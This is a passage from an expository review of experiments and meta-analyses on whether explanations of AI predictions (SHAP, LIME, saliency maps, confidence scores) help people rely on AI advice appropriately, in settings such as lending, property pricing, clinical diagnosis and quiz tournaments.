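According to LIME, the AI relied most on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in the borrower's favour. In the last round, when explanations were no longer shown, people who had seen them earlier gave competitiveness 149 percent more weight and patience 59 percent more. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change.

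However, people learned selectively, keeping the lessons that agreed with what they already believed. At the start they gave agreeableness by far the most weight, but LIME showed that it hardly mattered to the AI. They relied on it less while they could see the explanations, then went back to it afterwards.

The explanations also made their decisions worse. People who saw only the AI's predictions chose correctly 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for people who also saw explanations. In the last round, the figures were 62.7 and 56.5 percent. Much of the difference came from decisions about borrowers who were very competitive but whom the AI expected to repay. People with explanations rejected the AI's advice on these borrowers 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for people without them. The AI had already taken competitiveness into account, so the people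 with explanations were in effect counting it twice.

This isn't necessarily a causal misreading, because an investor in this game only needs to predict who will repay, not change anyone's competitiveness. The experiment shows that an explanation can change how people judge others even after it is no longer shown, but it doesn't show whether they think competitiveness makes people keep the money.

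### Estate agents and an unfamiliar market

Bauer and colleagues ran their second experiment with experts, who might be harder to influence. They asked 153 people from the German property industry to estimate the asking price per square metre of real flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, the experts stated how much each of these raised or lowered the price.

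Some experts worked alone, some saw an AI's price prediction, and some also saw SHAP values in euros. Those with SHAP values changed their beliefs by €299 on average, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Bauer and colleagues describe the change with a weighted average:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

They estimate that seeing the explanations led experts to put about a quarter of the weight on the SHAP value and the rest on their old belief. For example, an expert who thought a high Green vote added €100, and then saw SHAP values averaging €652, would now think it added about 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 652 = €238.

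The experts were selective too. When they were confident in a belief, a SHAP value with the same sign influenced them about three times as much as one with the opposite sign.

The last flat was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Nobody had any help with this one. The average estimates were:

| Green vote in the district | Worked alone | Had seen predictions | Had seen predictions and SHAP values |
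|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had implied a difference of about €1,265 between districts with a high and a low Green vote. Experts who had seen these values put the difference in Chemnitz at €2,952, more than twice as much. Each expert priced only one flat there, so each average behind that figure probably comes from about 20 people or fewer, and its exact size is unreliable. These experts' estimates were not significantly further from the actual prices than the other experts' estimates.

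A high Green vote is plausibly a sign of the kind of district that is expensive in Frankfurt, and the experts probably didn't think that voting Green itself raises prices. But someone who saw the vote as a sign would have had reason to ask whether it also indicated expensive districts in Chemnitz. Applying the figure to another market makes more sense for a cause than for a local correlation, although people also overextend correlations.

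Bauer and colleagues asked what a balcony contributes to the price of a flat, but not whether an owner should build one. The second question would separate a causal belief from a predictive one, as the advice to Tom did. None of these experiments asked experts such a question. The property experts also had no client and got no feedback between estimates. An agent who overprices a real flat may find out within weeks, when nobody wants to view it. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns what the refused applicants would have done, so a mistaken belief about debt could survive much longer.

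## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

A loan officer who uses the second lender's model has to decide whether to accept each applicant's score, and the model will be wrong about some of them. If the SHAP table helps the officer notice which ones, it is useful even if the officer learns nothing about what makes people default. To test whether explanations help in this way, researchers give people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, show an explanation to some of them, and record which advice they follow.

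### How researchers measure calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* if it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right. The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but what they say doesn't always match what they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people how confident they were in a model that predicted apartment prices. On a five-point scale, people who saw the formula of a simple model rated their confidence 0.25 points higher than people who saw a more complicated model as a black box. But the two groups' own price estimates were equally close to the model's predictions.

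Stated trust did predict behaviour in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Participants solved 30 problems with an AI's advice and rated their trust in it after each one. The more they trusted the AI, the more often they switched from their own answer to the AI's on the next problem, whether the AI was right or wrong. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. So a rise in trust may be good or bad, even when it changes behaviour.

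Researchers therefore have to score people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Overreliance* means following wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice. In an invented example, a loan officer gets an AI's advice on 100 applicants, and the advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
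| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 64 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 68 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the AI more often, probably reports more trust, and makes six more correct decisions. But the officer is no better at telling right advice from wrong, since the acceptance rate is 30 points higher for right advice in both columns. Accuracy improves only because most of the advice is right. The officer would make 80 correct decisions by accepting all of it.

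For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple formula. Let p be the share of the advice that is right, a the acceptance rate for right advice, and b the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If an explanation raises both a and b by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.1, or six percentage points. The same explanation would not change accuracy if the AI were right half the time, and would lower it if the AI were right less often.

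Some early evidence in favour of explanations looks much weaker on re-examination. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone would have done better. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, noted that the explanations in that experiment had made people accept more of the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

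Agreement has another weakness as a measure, because the officer might have made the same decision without the AI. Most recent experiments therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 used this design. About half used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

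- *relative AI reliance*: when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often the person switches to the right answer;
- *relative self-reliance*: when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often the person keeps the right answer.

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so we can't judge much about a person's reliance from either score alone.

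*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment in which 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. The AI was right in 1,674 of the 2,160 cases. In 481 of those, the person's first answer was wrong. The person switched to the right answer after the AI's suggestion in 200 of the 481, so relative AI reliance was 42 percent. In another 203 cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The person kept the right answer in 109 of them, so relative self-reliance was 54 percent. People therefore rejected more than half of the advice that would have corrected them and gave up almost half of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

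### Apartment prices with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can see exactly how a model works notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The model was a linear regression with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

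The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the predictions, but they didn't follow them any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

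The researchers made up the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants, where prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country.

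One possible reason is that people focused so much on the formula that they didn't notice the odd apartment. Another is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants could still see their guess about the model's prediction on the screen while they estimated the price, and those who understood the formula had guessed high.

The other two experiments help to separate these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, had no guessing step, which removed that anchor, but the harm came back. It disappeared or nearly disappeared for people who also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that anchoring wasn't the main problem and that people had overlooked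 the bathrooms.

The formula was still useful to the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large weight on bathrooms and knew it would make the model's prediction wrong. Reading a model seems to help people who are looking for faults, as it helped Rudin's team with the electrical grid, but the participants were only trying to price an apartment. The participants were also members of the public using one simple model, and professional valuers might have noticed the bathrooms without a warning.

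### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Many models can give each prediction a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A score of 90 percent is well calibrated if about nine in ten predictions with that score are correct. Users need to know how likely a prediction is to be correct to decide how much to trust it, and a score is much shorter than an explanation.

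Zhang and colleagues compared the two. People predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, saw the AI's prediction, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. The researchers used equal numbers of cases from each level of the AI's confidence, so that the AI was often unsure. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and people alone were right about 65 percent.

In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants saw the AI's confidence in a message such as "correct 9 times out of 10". They switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, and seemed to switch a little less when it was below 60 percent. People who didn't see the message switched about equally often at every confidence level. Confidence scores improved calibration but didn't make the final decisions more accurate, because people had usually already reached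 the same answer when the AI's confidence was high, and the cases where it was low were hard for people too, so their own judgement was no better.

The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a chart of Shapley values. People who saw the chart switched about equally often whatever the AI's confidence, like people who saw only the prediction. The chart could plausibly have helped, because the bars for and against a high income nearly balance when the AI is unsure, and a reader could take that as a warning. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it did show a clear difference between the chart and the confidence score.

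*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that advice from an AI slightly raised people's confidence in their own decisions, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,626 people. They chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that always following it wouldn't be the best strategy. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

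People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their results. Explanations often helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In a pilot study, the harm was smaller when the AI also highlighted words that counted against its answer. Bansal and colleagues then highlighted these words only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve the final decisions.

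The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated. Current language models are much better at logic questions than Bansal and colleagues' system was, so a similar experiment would need harder questions. The finding about people may hold for longer. An explanation that increases agreement whether or not the AI is right raises accuracy more when the AI is better, by the formula above, so accuracy figures from strong AI systems may hide poor calibration.

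### Why wrong advice becomes more convincing

An explanation may have an effect just by being present, whatever it contains. To measure this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that priced Airbnb listings in New York and asked which model would be more accurate. One had been trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Some participants saw SHAP values, and some saw a placebo, bars with random lengths.

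People with SHAP picked the better model 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for people with the random bars and 50 percent for guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group was looking at the models' prediction errors, which were also on the screen. Without that group, the researchers would have given SHAP credit for all of its 11.6-point advantage over guessing. Two linear regressions, which people could interpret directly from their weights, did no better than the placebo overall, at 50.9 and 54.2 percent. This experiment only tested whether people could choose the better model, and someone who can't do that might still be able to spot a bad prediction.

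Explanations may also encourage people to hand over responsibility. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature-based explanations. They report that the explanations directly reduced overreliance on the AI's advice, but also increased it indirectly by making the AI seem more competent and by leading people to attribute more of the responsibility to it.

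If this is right, it would explain why explanations so often make little difference on average. But the evidence for the second effect is weaker than it seems, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the participants' trust. People who find the task difficult might trust the AI more and also follow its wrong advice more often, without the first causing the second.

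### Clinicians with a biased model

Explanations should be most useful when a model relies on something obviously irrelevant, like the snow behind the wolves. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were randomly assigned to see explanations along with the AI's predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

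Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. McKnight's Senior Living reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model's explanations revealed its bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, for example, although it was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

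Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and explanations than without AI. The biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers concluded that the explanations hadn't reduced the harm.

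This is stronger evidence than most of the experiments with members of the public, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their own work. They could tell lungs from bones on an X-ray, and the explanation highlighted bone instead of lung. Perhaps they didn't know what an explanation of a sound network should look like. Saliency maps can also highlight parts of an image that don't matter to the network, so a highlighted bone doesn't prove that the network is faulty, and these clinicians had no way to test whether it was.

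Explanations of a good model may not help experts much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and some of it could be due to the surgeons' familiarity with the scans, since they saw the map last.

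### When explanations make checking cheaper

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a reason for these mixed results. They suggested that people who overrely on AI weigh the effort of checking its advice against the expected benefit, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. Raees and Papangelis give the example that people check an AI's advice more carefully when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are only judging the mood of a tweet.

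Suppose a loan officer knows that the AI misjudges 20 percent of applicants, and that catching a mistake is worth £50. A check that catches every mistake is worth £10 per file on average. If the check takes £15 of the officer's time, the officer will sensibly skip it and accept the advice. An explanation that reduced the cost to £5 would make the check worthwhile, and overreliance would fall.

A SHAP table doesn't make the AI's recommendation much easier to check. To find out whether "plus 9" for debt is reasonable, the officer would have to assess the applicant's risk independently, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. An explanation that mentions a missed payment on 3 March is easier to check, because the officer can look in the file. The officer would find out if the AI had invented the payment, but the AI may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real one.

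Some explanations make advice easier to accept but no easier to check. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a beer review that starts with praise and ends with a complaint. If the AI highlights only the praise, a hurried reader may stop there and agree that the review is positive.

Long explanations from language models may have the same drawback. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right. Koch suggests that people treat length and fluency as signs of expertise. Another possible reason is that long explanations take longer to check. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations helped people judge when to hand a decision to the AI. These explanations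 showed people where the model's reasoning differed from their own, so they knew what to check.

The best recent evidence on explanations that people can check comes from quiz tournaments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 24 matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams made 1,440 such decisions.

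The teams were right 42.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI answers, and 81.7 percent of the time afterwards. Choosing one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4 percent, and always knowing which agent to believe would have given only 77.6 percent. Reliance errors were rare compared with the other experiments. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7 percent of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of the cases where they could have.

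Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12 percent more appropriate switching, in which teams abandoned a wrong answer for a right one. This fits the account based on how much effort checking takes, since the players had the question in front of them and could see whether the clue was there. In one case, an agent that was 95 percent confident agreed with the team, and another that was 80 percent confident disagreed. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it relied on the text of the question, and they switched to the right answer.

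The confidence scores were much less useful here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When teams chose an answer because of its confidence score, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. The agents came from different developers, and a score of 90 percent from one didn't mean the same as 90 percent from another.

Agreement between agents had more influence than confidence or explanations. It was the reason for 54.8 percent of revised answers, compared with 4.4 percent for explanations. Agreement could also mislead teams. When a team had a wrong answer and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

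Players weren't especially good at judging explanations, either. Gor and colleagues measured 57 properties of each explanation and looked at which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that the team would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs of a right answer. But players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the wording of the question. Grounding in evidence was the only property among the best predictors of both.

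The 12 percent figure is a correlation. Nobody assigned explanations at random. An agent that cites clues may also be a better agent, or may cite them mostly on easier questions. Gor and colleagues say their design can't establish causality. To test whether citations help, researchers could randomly show the same answers with or without them, and measure the effect separately for right and wrong answers.

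### When people have to think first

Overreliance may also fall if people have to think before they accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*, in 2021. An interface might make people wait, or ask them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list these designs and second opinions among the few interventions that have improved reliance, and explanations based on features or examples among those that had no effect.

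Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment fits this finding, although they designed it for another purpose. People who had to price the three-bathroom apartment before seeing the model weren't misled by its formula. They had probably noticed the bathrooms because they first saw the apartment without distractions.

Asking people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice lets researchers measure who changed their mind, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a decision first, so those 20 may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in an office where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

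Prompting people to think more about an AI's suggestion doesn't always improve their decisions. Chen, Luo and Sra compared six kinds of help in their diabetes experiment, with 18 people in each group. Showing people the AI's confidence significantly improved their accuracy. Asking them reflective questions about the AI's suggestion didn't, and neither did asking them to enter their own confidence, although that made them more engaged. The researchers suspect that the questions demanded too much effort. But with groups this small, help that works moderately well could easily fail to show a significant effect.

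People make different mistakes when they trust an AI too much than when they trust it too little, so they may need different help in each case. Srinivasan and Thomason had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients, with advice from a simulated AI that gave explanations only when their trust was low or high. When someone rated their trust below 5 out of 10, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When they rated it above 8, the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong.

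The supporting explanations reduced underreliance among people with low trust by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task, and the counterarguments reduced overreliance among people with high trust by 10 to 23 percent. Neither gain came with an equal increase in the opposite mistake, so these explanations improved calibration rather than just raising or lowering trust. Always showing the same explanations helped less, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate.

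The explanations may not be the only cause of the improvement, because people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, and the wait alone may have made them think. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance among people with high trust. For people with low trust, Srinivasan and Thomason tried a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, which didn't help. But that delay came before the advice, when people had nothing to think about yet, so the result doesn't show whether a pause after the advice would have helped.

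The groups are also harder to compare than in an ordinary randomised experiment. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared only the moments when people reported low or high trust. An explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI on later problems, so by the middle of the session the low-trust moments in one group may have involved different kinds of people and problems from those in another.

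A lender copying this design would also need to know how much each loan officer trusted the model at any moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour during the task, but couldn't do it accurately enough. The lender would have to ask its officers after every file, as the researchers did, and rely on them to keep answering honestly.

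## What the pooled results show

Many experiments on reliance, such as Zhang and colleagues' test of a Shapley chart, were too small to detect a modest benefit. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise results, which usually come from larger experiments.

The experiments use different tasks and scoring, so researchers first convert each result to a common scale:

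standardised effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically fall from the average. Suppose loan officers who see only a model's advice get 70 percent of their decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If officers who also see a SHAP table average 75 percent, the effect is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

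An average effect can be reported with a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, and a *prediction interval*, which shows where the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall. The prediction interval is wider because explanations may help in one setting and do harm in another.

### Explained advice and advice alone

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 14, and a longer version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 27. All three covered classification tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, and measured how often people were right.

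| | Articles | Explained advice against no advice | Explained advice against advice alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People given explained advice do clearly better than people with no help, but nearly all of that gain comes from the advice itself. The effect of adding an explanation is statistically significant only in the last row. The estimate is the same as in 2024, but more data narrowed the interval.

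With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every 110. People could make this gain without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, an explanation that made people accept both right and wrong advice 1.5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9 points. Haag notes that accuracy doesn't capture calibration.

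The meta-analyses also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations. The most heavily weighted of their 11 comparisons with advice alone tested whether knowing how certain an AI is about a dog's breed helps people. Haag counts some people who saw confidence scores as part of the group without explanations. If confidence scores help people, this would make explanations look less useful in Haag's analysis.

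In 2026 Haag also compared types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the experiments used post-hoc explanations, so the pooled figures provide little evidence about whether people would rely more appropriately on an interpretable model.

### Larger gains in weaker studies

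Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they left out some results. Without random assignment, the group with explanations might end up with more careful participants, who would do better even without explanations.

The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

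Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain. The pattern was less regular in the 2024 version, at 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38. But in both versions the studies with the most serious flaws reported by far the largest gains, so the true benefit of explanations is probably even smaller than the average.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) selected 90 of 1,305 studies for *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak on the paper's own scale.

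The 90 pooled studies include work on data governance and interface design as well as decision-making. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. Because the studies differ so much, it is hard to know what their average measures.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that explanations calibrate trust, because explanations might raise trust in good and bad models alike. If they instead raised trust in good models and lowered it in bad ones by the same amount, calibration would improve but average trust wouldn't change.

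Atf and Lewis make a related distinction between trust, a user's attitude, and trustworthiness, a property of the system, and they advise designers to work on trustworthiness. They also describe an experiment on Covid misinformation in which explanations increased trust more for false claims than for true ones. Similarly, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate.

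### Reviews of clinicians

A *systematic review* searches the literature by fixed rules but doesn't necessarily calculate an average. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) screened 778 articles published by March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies, had no clear effect in three, and raised or lowered it in the other two, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. All ten studies had a moderate or higher risk of bias.

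Counting studies in this way gives a study of two doctors as much weight as one of 295. The larger study found that doctors who thought an AI's results were more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. That is a correlation between two opinions, and a doctor who likes a system may well rate it highly on both explainability and trust.

Some of the ten studies also show that trust and the quality of decisions don't always rise together. In one, X-ray annotations helped doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnose more accurately, but didn't make them more confident. In another, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept an AI's chemotherapy recommendations, but didn't help them spot the wrong ones.

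Two newer reviews give different impressions of how well explanations work in medicine:

| | Effect on performance | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* | Better in 5 of 13 studies, no effect in 6, worse in 2 | Higher in 4 of 10 studies, no effect in 3, lower in 3 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Better in 23 of 34 studies, no change in 4 | Higher in 24 of 33 assessments, mixed in 7 |

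The second review looks more favourable partly because it sometimes credits explanations with the effect of the AI's advice. For example, it counts the experiment with neurosurgeons as a success for explanations, although nearly all of their improvement came from the AI's prediction. The first review makes the relevant comparison, between AI with explanations and AI without them.

The first review also points out that lower trust can be a good result. In two of its studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which could make them less likely to follow it.

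### People and AI together

A lender might also ask whether its officers and its model do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23).

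When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, but when people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On bird photographs, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

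Explanations made almost no difference:

| | Against people alone | Against the better of people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work. But their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because the two rows come from largely different experiments. For example, if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

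The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers on generative AI appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35).

This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). That is the best pooled evidence in favour of explanations, but, as in the 2024 comparison, the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The team also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and treats the finding as exploratory. Because the comparison is with people who had no AI, it can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of better advice.

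### Experiments that let people learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined all 74 papers behind that average and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without ever finding out the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which people got this feedback.

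In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better, with an effect of +0.30. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. This pattern makes sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with wrong advice.

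The positive estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 of the 370 results and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the pool varied feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have used easier tasks or better explanations. The coding of explanations is also a little uncertain, since Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations and Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists 142.

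If explanations need feedback to be useful, they may be less useful in lending, because loan officers get feedback late or not at all. A lender could instead train its officers on old files with known outcomes, though these would cover only people who got a loan.

### Where the pools agree and what they average over

In the performance meta-analyses, AI advice usually helps people, and explanations add little on average. The agreement among these analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some of their data. For example, Schemmer and colleagues and Haag both include Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The 2026 update by Vaccaro's team is the most independent, and explanations look better in it than in the others.

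The averages also combine very different results. Schemmer and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for the effect of adding explanations to advice. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a new experiment could find that explanations lower them by six points or raise them by seven. At one extreme of the pool, people choosing insulin doses did much better when they saw similar cases, though only 15 people saw them. At the other, people predicting rearrest did worse with explanations than with advice alone.

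Extreme results like these may be rare. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared, and the average effect was still only 0.10. So in most of these experiments, explanations probably made little difference to overall accuracy.

A small overall difference can hide large effects that cancel out. Explanations may help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found. They may also help some people and harm others, as happened when clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Researchers could pool the evidence on calibration directly if the results of every experiment included how often people accepted right and wrong advice, reported separately, with and without explanations.

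## Evidence from systems in use

Mistakes matter more when a system is in use than they did in most of those experiments, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. But organisations rarely show explanations to a randomly chosen part of their staff, so most of the evidence consists of single cases. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception, a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020.

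### Counsellors and jobseekers with degrees

Counsellors at the service have to rate every newly registered jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, meaning being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers gave them an XGBoost model that produced a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or replace the model's rating, and then stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

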